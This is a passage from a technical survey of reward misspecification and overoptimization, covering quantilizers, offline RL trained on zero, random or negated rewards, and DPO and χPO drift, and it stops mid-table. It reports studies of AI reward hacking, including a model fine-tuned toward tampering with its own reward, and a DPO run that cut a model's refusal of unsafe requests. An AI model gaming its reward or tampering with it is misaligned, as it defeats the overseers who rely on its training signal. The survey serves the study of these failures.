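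The bound limits harm only relative to the base distribution. A 0.001-quantilizer can cause, on average, a thousand times as much harm as the people it imitates, which may be acceptable for typing errors but not for a disaster that people cause once in ten thousand attempts. Designers usually want results that people seldom achieve, which requires a small q. If the base distribution produces a good solution 1% of the time and a hack 0.01% of the time, a 0.01-quantilizer picks the hack at most 1% of the time. If the frequencies are reversed and the hack scores higher, no value of q gives mostly good solutions.

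*Embedded Agency* notes that quantilization is appealing because it doesn't require trusting any individual action, but leaves open how to estimate the expected error and how much risk to accept. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* addresses this by suggesting that designers first find a statistical bound on the proxy's reliability and then use it to set q. But the bound would have to hold for the rare, high-scoring behaviors on which data are scarcest.

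Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more skeptical. It argues that weaker optimization restricts all of an agent's planning and loses too much performance to be a worthwhile safeguard. The loss probably varies a lot between tasks. In a boat-racing game that Everitt and colleagues discuss, an RL agent circled a lagoon to hit the same targets repeatedly, and scored only about 20% more than a boat that won the race. They estimate that a quantilizer could choose among a large range of winning strategies by giving up only about that 20%.

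Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee much faster. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps and people take each one independently 10% of the time, so they complete the plan about once in ten billion attempts. If each step is the top-scoring choice at its stage, an agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer to every step completes the plan every time. The factor-of-ten limit still holds for harm that adds up over the steps, but not for harm that arises from their combination. Similarly, quantilizing a language model's tokens one at a time with q = 0.5 can make a 100-token response about 10³⁰ times as likely. Quantilizing whole plans or responses avoids this compounding, but good ones may be so rare that q has to be tiny.

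### Flawed and lucky demonstrations

A quantilizer can amplify a flaw that the demonstrations already contain. If 5% of recorded games use a trick that earns the highest proxy scores, a 0.5-quantilizer uses it in 10% of its games and a 0.05-quantilizer uses it in all of them. People can check a fixed set of demonstrations for such tricks, but they can't check everything a language model might write.

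The choice of base distribution matters for the same reason. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules that tend to seek power when their base distribution weights all outcomes equally. That distribution isn't based on human behavior, so it doesn't keep the quantilizer close to what people ordinarily do.

Repeating the selection makes this worse, because the density ratio can reach (1/q)^k after k rounds at fraction q. In a related experiment, *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on its own successful attempts at one task, then used the new version to generate attempts at the next. The last task, used only for testing, let the model tamper with its own reward. When every attempt started afresh, the researchers found no tampering and stopped two of three runs early because gaming wasn't spreading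 to new tasks. The model learned more gaming when it could make several attempts within one conversation. Both versions selected successful attempts, so the difference came from which attempts were available to select. The experiments were small, and the researchers caution against drawing conclusions about commercial training from them.

Luck causes a different problem. Taylor's definition ranks actions by expected reward, but a recorded game has only one score. Suppose half the players play safely and always score 1, while the others gamble, with a 10% chance of scoring 5 and a 90% chance of scoring 0. Copying everyone earns 0.75 on average. The top 5% of games are all gambles that paid off, so copying them means always gambling, which earns 0.5 on average. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* shows that when scores are noisy, a search method that repeatedly refocuses on the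 highest-scoring percentage of its candidates optimizes a quantile of the score, not its average. Mistaking luck for a good strategy in this way is a form of the winner's curse, and it occurs even if the scoring rule is exactly what the designers want.

### A maximizer with a few bits

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is hardly different from a maximizer with a very short output. In a fixed list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution, one of the first 1/q or so will probably be in the top fraction q, and specifying its position takes about log₂(1/q) bits. A maximizer limited to that many bits of output can therefore do about as well as the quantilizer. The limit is about 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and about 30 bits for q = one in a billion.

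If the base distribution favors strategies with short descriptions, the best strategy that n bits can describe has a base probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q near 2⁻ⁿ will find it or something that scores as well. If a short computer program could do great damage, a quantilizer with a very small q might well run it.

This second half of the argument depends on the base distribution. If the base consists of human behavior, two bits of selection only allow a choice among four things a person might have done, so a dangerous program that no person would write cannot be selected, however short it is. The number of bits is the quantilizer's KL divergence in other units (4.6 nats equal 6.6 bits), and it measures how much selection takes place but not what the selection favors. The objection does show that quantilization offers little protection when q is extremely small or people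 cannot vouch for the base distribution.

### Softer selection for robot movements

More recent tests have mostly used softer forms of best-of-n. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking ...*, studied a simulated robot arm whose policy takes camera images and instructions as input. At each decision, the fixed policy proposes up to 75 short movement sequences, and a simulator scores each for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately put errors into this simulator. In one version, they added random errors of about 10 cm to the predicted object positions. In two others, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands.

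Across 60 test cases, executing the policy's first proposal completed the task safely in 43.8% of episodes. Choosing the best of 75 proposals raised this to 49.8% with an accurate simulator and to 47.0% on average with the flawed simulators. Selection helped overall, but considering more proposals sometimes reduced safe completion. In one group of tasks near simulated human hands, where the arm responded too strongly in the simulator, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 proposals to 70% with 75. In a soda-handover task with errors in the predicted positions, it fell from 50% with five proposals to 10% with 75, although each figure comes from only ten episodes.

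The position errors were equally large whether or not a movement was typical of the policy. This suggests that the losses in those tests came from selection among ordinary candidates, not from extrapolation. A further check supports this. For one set of saved decisions, the researchers always chose the proposal with the most predicted progress among those the simulator rated safe. With five proposals to choose from, 95 of the chosen movements were unsafe, and with 75 proposals, 161 were. No filter that relies on the same simulator could remove these unsafe movements.

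Khattar and colleagues then replaced the top choice with soft best-of-n selection among the 75 proposals. This resembles quantilization, although a quantilizer treats everything in its top fraction alike. The table shows the best result for each kind of error.

| Error in the simulator | Safe completion, top choice | Safe completion, soft selection | Violations, top choice | Violations, soft selection |
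|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Wrong object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

The gains are modest, and the best selection strength differed for each kind of error. With 600 episodes per setting and four strengths to choose from, some of the improvement may also be due to chance.

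## Offline RL trained on wrong rewards

Carey's quantilizers copied the actions in the highest-scoring recorded games. Offline RL also learns from a fixed dataset, but it estimates how good each action is and builds a new policy from those estimates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes offline RL as attractive where exploration would be expensive, dangerous, slow or unethical.

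Many offline algorithms are designed to keep the policy close to recorded behavior. To test how much this protects against a bad reward, researchers have replaced the recorded rewards with meaningless or misleading ones.

### Q-learning on a fixed record

The record consists of transitions. Each one gives a state s, the action a that the behavior policy took there, the reward r and the next state s′. Q-learning uses them to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s, by repeatedly moving the estimate toward

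r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here γ is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′.

Some of those actions may not appear in the record. Suppose the record shows one action in s′, worth 5 points, and the network guesses arbitrarily at the values of nine others, with 12 as its highest guess. The update uses the 12. An agent that could act would try that action, get a poor result and correct its estimate. An offline agent can't do this, so the error remains and later updates pass it back to earlier states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that standard algorithms trained on a fixed dataset did worse than the policy that produced the data, even when that policy was mediocre.

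Rarely recorded actions cause a related problem. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives the example of choosing the option with the highest average recorded reward. A poor option with very few records can have the highest average by luck, so the winner's curse can occur even within the data's support.

Pessimistic algorithms address both problems by lowering the estimates for poorly recorded actions:

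cautious value = Q(s, a) − Γ(s, a)

The penalty Γ is larger where data are scarcer, often in proportion to 1/√n for an action with n records. At that rate, a penalty of 10 points with one record falls to 1 point with 100 records. Other algorithms get a similar effect by keeping the policy close to recorded actions or by computing updates from recorded actions only. With pessimism, the data need to cover only what a good policy would do, not every possible action. However, the policy avoids poorly recorded regions even if they are good, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

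All of this assumes that the recorded rewards are correct. Pessimism was developed to handle missing data, not incorrect rewards.

### Zeros, random numbers and negated rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, including those used for tuning, mostly to find out what wrong rewards do. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. Of the five algorithms they used, ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, CQL and IQL are popular in practice, and Decision Transformer predicts actions from a desired total reward instead of maximizing reward.

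Li and colleagues took half of their main datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline RL. These datasets cover three simulated robots. Hopper has one leg and walker2d has two, and an episode ends early if either falls. Halfcheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps. The "random" data come from an untrained policy and the "medium" data from a partly trained one. The table shows ATAC's results, averaged over ten runs, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Behavior cloning trains a network to copy the recorded actions.

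| Dataset | Recorded behavior | Behavior cloning | True reward | Zeros | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |

On hopper's medium data, agents trained on any of the wrong rewards, including the negated true reward, did better than both behavior cloning and agents trained on the true reward. Hopper's true reward gives a point for each step upright and more for moving forward, so the negated version penalizes staying upright. An agent that maximized it would fall over at once, but the ATAC agents trained on the negated reward stayed up for 998 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 808 with the true reward and 541 with behavior cloning.

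Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed from the data every transition in which hopper or walker2d falls. Otherwise, the algorithm would have treated a fall as a state that the agent can remain in without leaving the data. But the removal also gives the algorithm information about what to avoid. When the researchers removed the falls and kept the true reward, ATAC's score on hopper's random data rose from 5.6 to 18.8. Much of the apparent advantage of wrong rewards on that data therefore came from the removal. On hopper's medium data, the same change raised the score only from 84.8 to 88.1.

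They also tuned each algorithm except Decision Transformer separately for each dataset and reward, using the true score to choose among up to four settings. A developer with only a wrong reward could not do this.

Results varied among the other algorithms. On walker2d's medium data, PSPI scored between 71 and 78 with wrong rewards, and Decision Transformer scored about 76 with every reward. CQL fell from 81.4 with the true reward to between 1 and 15 with wrong ones. But it also scored only 2.1 with the true reward without the falls, so the wrong rewards may not have caused its failure.

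### A gridworld with lava

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small gridworld where touching a key earns 1 point and touching lava loses 1. When they recorded the data, they stopped each run that touched lava and let the others continue to the time limit. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. The data therefore contains examples of how to continue after reaching the key, but none of how to continue after touching lava.

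They trained agents with PEVI, a simple pessimistic algorithm that starts from the lowest possible value for everything and subtracts a penalty for rarely recorded actions. It gives the lowest value to any run that ends early, because nothing in the data shows what comes next. All three wrong rewards produced the same policy, which reached the key, while behavior cloning failed.

The researchers call this tendency to stay within the data over the long term a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, even though nobody programmed the constraint:

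maximize the expected total of recorded rewards, subject to spending no time outside the data's support

Pessimism can enforce the constraint by penalizing each step outside the data. Suppose that actions have deterministic outcomes, an episode lasts H steps, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The total rewards of any two policies then differ by at most 2H. If each penalty is more than 2H, a policy can't gain by leaving the data, whatever rewards were recorded. For a 1,000-step episode, a penalty just above 2,000 would be enough.

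The recorded reward then only affects the choice among policies that stay within the training distribution, and that choice hardly matters if all of them are good. Li and colleagues say that data have a positive bias when every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem also earns a high true reward.

### What the theorem requires

Their main theorem combines this bias with pessimism. It makes the following assumptions:

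- The recorded rewards, right or wrong, lie between −1 and 1.
- The data include every state and action that the best policy would visit.
- For every wrong reward under consideration, any policy that nearly solves the constrained problem earns a true reward within about ε of the best possible.
- Allowing a slightly higher chance of leaving the data changes the best achievable recorded reward only slightly. This always holds if episodes have a fixed maximum length.
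- The algorithm is pessimistic enough. Li and colleagues prove that ATAC, PSPI and several others can be, but they give no such proof for CQL, IQL or Decision Transformer.

The learned policy's true reward is then within about ε of the best possible, and the policy is unlikely to leave the data. The remaining error shrinks with more data and more pessimism. The theorem doesn't cover the practical difficulty of finding such a policy.

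The third assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, so it matters which datasets satisfy it. Data from an optimal policy do, because the only way to stay within the data is to follow that policy. All five algorithms reached expert-level scores with every wrong reward when trained on the expert data for walker2d and halfcheetah. Data can also satisfy the assumption if whoever collected them stopped each run before it went badly wrong. But data from an expert who occasionally makes serious mistakes may not, because the support includes those mistakes.

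### Where wrong rewards did harm

Halfcheetah cannot fall and all its episodes have the same length, so staying inside the data is a weak sign of how well it runs. Medium-replay data have a different problem, which is that they contain the behavior of many policies from different stages of training, so a policy can stay inside them in many ways. Medium-expert data combine the behavior of a partly trained policy with that of an expert. The table again shows results for ATAC.

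| Dataset | Recorded behavior | Behavior cloning | True reward | Zeros | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-replay | 27.2 | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

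Halfcheetah's medium-expert data comes from a partly trained policy that scores about 41 and an expert that scores about 88. ATAC scored 41.0 when trained on this data with negated rewards, while behavior cloning, which ignores the reward, scored 67.9. ATAC probably learned to imitate the worse policy, which would let it follow the wrong reward while staying within the data.

On the medium-replay data for hopper and walker2d, ATAC scored between 18 and 53 points lower with wrong rewards than with the true reward. It still scored far above behavior cloning, so the survival instinct helped even there. The protection was weaker with other algorithms. On hopper's medium-replay data, PSPI's score fell from 101.4 to between 31 and 47, and IQL's from 61.0 to between 1 and 17.

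Li and colleagues conclude that broader data can make offline RL more sensitive to a bad reward, contrary to the usual advice to collect data as varied as possible. On hopper, for example, switching ATAC from the medium data to the more varied medium-replay data raised its score from 84.8 to 101.5 with the true reward but lowered it from 91.5 to 48.1 with the negated one. The datasets differ in more than variety, because the medium-replay behavior is also much worse on average. But the high score with the true reward shows that the medium-replay data were sufficient to learn a good policy.

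They recommend training every new offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as true ones, and they use the worst result to measure a dataset's bias:

estimated bias = best possible return / (best possible return − worst return with a wrong reward)

Applying this to ATAC's scores, with 100 as the best possible, gives a bias of about 12 for hopper's medium data, 1.9 for its medium-replay data and 1.7 for halfcheetah's medium-expert data.

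### Robot arms and filtered safety data

The other main datasets came from 15 robot-arm tasks in the Meta-World benchmark. With negated rewards, ATAC inserted a peg into a hole in 92% of attempts, compared with 82% with the true reward and 58% with behavior cloning. On the drawer-opening task, ATAC succeeded in 35% to 69% of attempts with wrong rewards and 72% with the true reward, but behavior cloning succeeded in 88%.

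The bias in these data also came from how Li and colleagues prepared them. They marked each success as a final state, which the algorithm treats as a state where the agent can stay forever, while failed runs timed out after 500 steps. They say that without these markers the data would generally have no positive bias, because successes and failures would be equally long.

A further experiment tested whether clean data are enough for safety. The researchers deleted every unsafe transition from 16 datasets in Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots, and ran ATAC on the true reward. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on nine tasks. The best specialized safety algorithm for each task did so on seven, although those algorithms had used the complete data. On the four tasks that involve circling, however, ATAC reached about 3 to 6 times the limit. Deleting unsafe behavior from the data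 therefore did not reliably keep it out of the learned policy.

### Which kinds of confinement protect

Hopper's robustness does not mean that every form of confinement protects against a bad reward. Behavior cloning also sticks to recorded actions, but it doesn't account for where they lead. If someone stopped a run just before an accident, the actions leading up to that point are still in the data, and copying them can take the policy into situations the data don't cover. Pessimistic algorithms favor actions expected to keep the policy within the data for the whole episode.

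Even long-term planning helps only if harmful behavior lies outside the data. The Hopper data met this condition because they contained no falls. A language model assigns some probability to almost every response, so its support doesn't exclude harmful responses in the same way.

Pessimism also lacks quantilization's limit on density ratios. In a dataset of a million transitions, a behavior that makes up 1% of the data appears 10,000 times, so a count-based penalty hardly affects it. If a wrong reward favors that behavior, the policy may use it all the time. More data of the same kind can therefore make rare flaws easier to exploit.

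Li and colleagues warn that offline RL may fail even with the correct reward if staying within the data conflicts with what a user wants. They give the example of social prejudice in the data, which changing the reward labels may not remove.

### Rewards learned from preferences

Shin, Dragan and Brown had independently found in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) that many D4RL tasks hardly need a reward. They used advantage-weighted regression, which copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected. The table shows average returns when they kept the true reward, replaced every reward with the dataset's average, or set every reward to zero.

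| Dataset | True reward | Average everywhere | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |

With zero rewards, this algorithm is the same as behavior cloning, so the high scores for halfcheetah and hopper mainly show that imitation was enough to score well. In the mazes, the recorded agent traveled to many places, so an agent can't learn which one is the goal by imitating it.

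Shin and colleagues then learned rewards from comparisons on tasks where the reward matters. They trained several reward models, found the pairs of recorded segments on which the models' predictions differed most, and collected a judgment of which segment was better. They then labeled all the data with the learned reward and ran offline RL. In most tests, the judgments came from the true reward, not from people.

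With 10 to 15 comparisons, the method reached 93.5% of true-reward performance in the small maze and 86.4% in the medium one, where 0% is a random policy. Randomly chosen comparisons gave 78.2% and 71.6%. The paper says that choosing pairs by disagreement beat random choice on all five tasks, but in its table random choice did better on a traffic-merging task (110.1% against 89.0%). In a pilot with six people, the method scored 122.6 in the medium maze, close to the 134.6 achieved with the true reward.

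The policies also learned behavior that no recorded run contained in full. In one maze, the data contained only trips between random points, but the learned policy circled the maze counterclockwise because a person had preferred segments that went that way. In another test, a pole balanced for 23 of 200 steps in random data and for 111 steps under the learned policy. Offline RL can therefore stay within recorded transitions and still combine them into new plans. This helps when the reward is right, but with a wrong reward, offline RL could combine harmless steps into a harmful plan.

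### Later tests and criticism

If a wrong reward can also produce high scores on D4RL, those scores are weak evidence of a learned reward's quality. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that most work on offline preference learning had used this benchmark. They built new datasets on which the survival instinct alone would not be enough and found that existing methods failed to learn many of the tasks properly, even with many comparisons.

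*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) calls D4RL's locomotion tasks the most widely used in offline RL research. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) tests a preference-learning method on D4RL but also measures how well the learned rewards correlate with the true ones, a measure that doesn't depend on the survival instinct.

A robotics experiment shows offline RL failing with a flawed learned reward. *DiWA* (2025) trained CQL on recordings of a robot at play, with rewards from an image classifier meant to recognize success. The classifier caught 98% of real successes, but only 41% of the moments it marked as successes were real. Every run diverged, which the paper attributes to the false rewards, the small number of successes in the data and extrapolation error. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. CQL was also the least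 robust algorithm on several of Li and colleagues' datasets, so a more pessimistic algorithm might have done better.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) cites evidence that offline RL generalizes better when data cover more states and actions, and argues that pessimism may hinder this generalization. It proposes an algorithm without penalties for uncertainty, which could improve performance if the recorded rewards are correct. But the survival instinct comes from pessimism, so removing the penalties could also remove the protection against wrong rewards.

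Others apply pessimism to the reward model itself. In *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Kang and Oh (2025) train a policy to earn more reward than the recorded behavior, and a reward model to minimize that advantage while staying close to the reward fitted to people's comparisons. If the comparisons don't show whether a new behavior is better than the recorded one, the algorithm treats it as no better. Kang and Oh prove a performance guarantee that depends on how well the data cover good behavior, and their method performed about as well as existing ones.

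More reward labels can also reduce this uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) splits the gap between the learned policy and the best one into a part due to the fixed data and a part due to uncertainty about rewards. Additional labels reduce only the second part, and they help most on states that the best policy would visit. Neither approach corrects consistent annotator mistakes, because the reward model would then assign wrong rewards with low uncertainty to behavior that the data cover well.

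## Direct preference optimization on a fixed dataset

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a form of offline training for language models. It trains a policy on a fixed set of compared responses, without a separate reward model and without generating new responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to PPO and found it at least as effective with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The policy often moves away from the recorded responses, even though it trains only on them.

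### From rewards to density ratios

DPO starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem, in which each density ratio w(y) equals exp(r(y)/β)/Z. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln w(y) + β ln Z

The first term, β ln w(y), is the policy's implicit reward. Z is impractical to compute for a language model, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out in the Bradley–Terry model. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers y⁺ to y⁻ is therefore

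1 / (1 + exp(−β (ln w(y⁺) − ln w(y⁻))))

The DPO loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of this probability. Each training step pushes the model toward the preferred response and away from the rejected one, and pushes harder if the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly.

β determines how far the policy must move to express a given preference. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. With β = 1, A's density ratio has to be 2.7 times B's. With β = 0.1, it has to be 22,000 times B's. If the data contain only one comparison of A and B, no ratio is large enough, because the loss keeps falling as the ratio grows. A variant called IPO avoids this by aiming for a fixed gap between the two implicit rewards.

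### Where the probability goes

The loss for a pair depends only on the relative size of the two density ratios. In this example, β is 0.1 and the policy starts by assigning equal probability to the two recorded responses.

| | Preferred response | Rejected response | All other responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Policy A | 50% | 0.5% | 49.5% | 0.49 |
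| Policy B | 1% | 0.01% | 98.99% | 0.49 |

Both trained policies have the same loss, but policy B has almost stopped giving the preferred response. Most of its probability is on responses that nobody compared.

PPO's KL penalty would respond to such a shift if the other responses had been rare, because it is averaged over the current policy's own responses. DPO's penalty applies only through the responses in the dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that a DPO policy can fit the true reward accurately on the data and still be infinitely far from the reference policy in KL divergence. In the paper's example, the reference policy produces only two of three possible responses. Suppose the implicit reward is 0.01 too low for both. With β = 0.1, each gets about 9.5% less probability than it should, and the third response gets the missing 9.5%.

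A language model gives every response some probability, so its divergence would be finite. But a response with a reference probability of one in a billion could gain just as much, and such a response is too rare to noticeably change the average reward error.

Song and colleagues also tested DPO with an added KL penalty, which they computed on fresh, unlabeled responses from the current policy. They used GPT-4 to judge the model's summaries of Reddit posts.

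| Model | Method | KL divergence | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO with added penalty | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO with added penalty | 49.0 | 50.5% |

The added penalty used no new preference labels, so the improvement came from restraining the policy rather than from better information about rewards. This is good evidence that some of DPO's harm comes from drift that isn't visible in the recorded responses.

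The probability can also move to responses with the opposite meaning. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained small models on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. They trace this to the vectors that represent words inside the model. Training pushes toward the difference between the vectors for the preferred and rejected words. If the words are similar, much of their shared meaning cancels, and the remaining direction can favor an unrelated or opposite word.

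The same effect lowered a model's refusal rate when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. The rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The original model already failed to refuse about a quarter of these requests, so DPO could lower the rate without moving the model outside its original support. Removing pairs whose responses had very similar internal representations prevented the problem, and worked better than adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the preferred responses.

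A shift toward responses outside the dataset can also be useful. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, where the second has features halfway between those of the first and third. If the data show only that the second is better than the first, training might change the three probabilities from equal to 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%. This is an improvement if the third response is the best and a failure if it is bad, but there is no way to tell which from the data.

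More coverage alone doesn't solve the problem. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when a model cannot represent the true reward exactly, DPO's result can depend on how often each pair appears in the data, even with unlimited comparisons. Some researchers now track directly how probabilities shift. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), for example, tracks the probabilities of preferred responses and of a fixed set of unrelated or corrupted ones. A fixed set can reveal broad shifts but may miss a bad response that isn't in it.

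### Win rates that rise and then fall

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, made the first systematic measurements of overoptimization in DPO. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They ran each method with seven values of β to vary the KL budget, which is how far the policy could move. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the dataset.

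With all three methods, win rates first rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. The 1B model's win rate declined almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. With large KL budgets, the 6.9B models did best after training on about a quarter of the data, or 23,000 comparisons. At that point they had not seen any comparison twice, so repeated training on the same examples can't explain the decline.

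The curve that Gao and colleagues used for RL also fits these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, the form they used for best-of-n, fits about equally well. The shape of the curve therefore doesn't show that DPO and PPO fail for the same reason.

Longer answers explain only part of the overoptimization. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the 2.8B model's training, overoptimization remained and may have worsened. At small KL divergences, the corrected model also had a lower win rate than the standard one. In a separate analysis, length predicted the implicit reward better in weaker models and under smaller KL budgets. A tight budget may therefore leave a model relying more on simple features such as length, even though it limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

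Ordinary training statistics were poor warning signs. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons was clearly related to the win rate. Falling probabilities of preferred responses were also an unreliable sign, because win rates initially improved while those probabilities fell.

The researchers attribute the decline to the fact that many policies fit a finite dataset equally well. For example, if one annotator prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, the loss is lowest whenever A and B have equal density ratios. A policy that splits its probability between A and B meets this condition, but so does one that nearly always gives an unseen response C. The researchers also trained a network on three demonstrations and one comparison in a small artificial task, and all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

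This explanation is plausible for language models too, but the summarization experiment doesn't test it directly, because the researchers did not measure whether the worse summaries were less like the training data. A similar pattern appeared with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a dialogue dataset, but they tested no model larger than 6.9 billion parameters.

### Replacing the logarithm

In 2024, Huang and colleagues proposed a remedy called χPO, which replaces ln w in the DPO loss with w + ln w. This amounts to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, if B's density ratio stays at 1, χPO requires a ratio of only 8.8 for A, compared with 22,000 for DPO.

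The difference matters most when a rare response is missing from the data. The next table adapts an example from the paper. With 100 comparisons, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The learned reward may then fail to distinguish them correctly. Both methods use the same learned reward and β = 0.1.

| Response | Before training | True reward | Learned reward | After DPO | After χPO |
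|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, common | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% | 93% |
| Good, rare | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Bad, rare | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 60% | 3% |
| Bad, common | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 4% |

The average true reward starts at 0.26. DPO lowers it to 0.20, and χPO raises it to 0.47, although neither method has any information about the rare responses.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's regret shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where C is the coverage coefficient of a good target policy and n the number of comparisons. DPO's guarantee instead depends on how well the data cover every policy it might learn. The proof for χPO uses the inequality between chi-squared divergence and reward error, and it needs several conditions:

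- The recorded responses come from the reference policy.
- Annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If preferences can form cycles, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on coverage of the best policy.
- The model can represent the ideal policy under the combined penalty.
- Implicit rewards stay within a fixed range for all responses, including unrecorded ones. The χPO loss itself uses only recorded pairs, so it doesn't enforce this everywhere.
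- The developer chooses β to suit C, which is unknown. Without that knowledge, the bound grows with C instead of √C.

The bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the largest possible true reward. This factor is about 7 for R = 1 and 22,000 for R = 5, so the guarantee can be very weak in practice.

The first condition often fails. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) points out that the popular UltraFeedback dataset contains responses from several models, including GPT-4. A developer training a smaller model usually can't compute the probabilities that those models gave to their responses. Barla and colleagues instead train several policies on separate parts of the data and favor responses on which the policies agree. This improved on DPO in tests with models of up to 34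 billion parameters, but their guarantee covers only a simplified setting with finite lists of prompts and responses and no generalization between them.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model. The table shows win rates judged by GPT-4o, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
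| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At the usual setting, β = 0.05 with one pass, DPO and χPO performed about equally well. χPO degraded much less than DPO under weak penalties and long training. It still lost 8.5 percentage points between one and four passes at β = 0.05, so it did not eliminate overoptimization. At the same β, χPO stays closer to the reference policy than DPO does, so the table doesn't show which method is better at equal distance from that policy.

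### Conservative training before online optimization

Developers sometimes use DPO first and then continue with online RL against a reward model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from June, reports that a cautious DPO stage makes the RL stage less safe, although it should make it safer if it starts the policy near the reward model's training data.

One study trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of β, then optimized each version on GSM8K math problems. The proxy reward was the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, also trained on UltraFeedback, and the true reward was the share of correct answers. To measure hacking, the study divided each reward by its starting value, subtracted the scaled true reward from the scaled proxy reward, and added up the positive gaps over training. It measured disagreement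 as the standard deviation of the three reward models' scores.

| β in DPO | Cumulative positive gap | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
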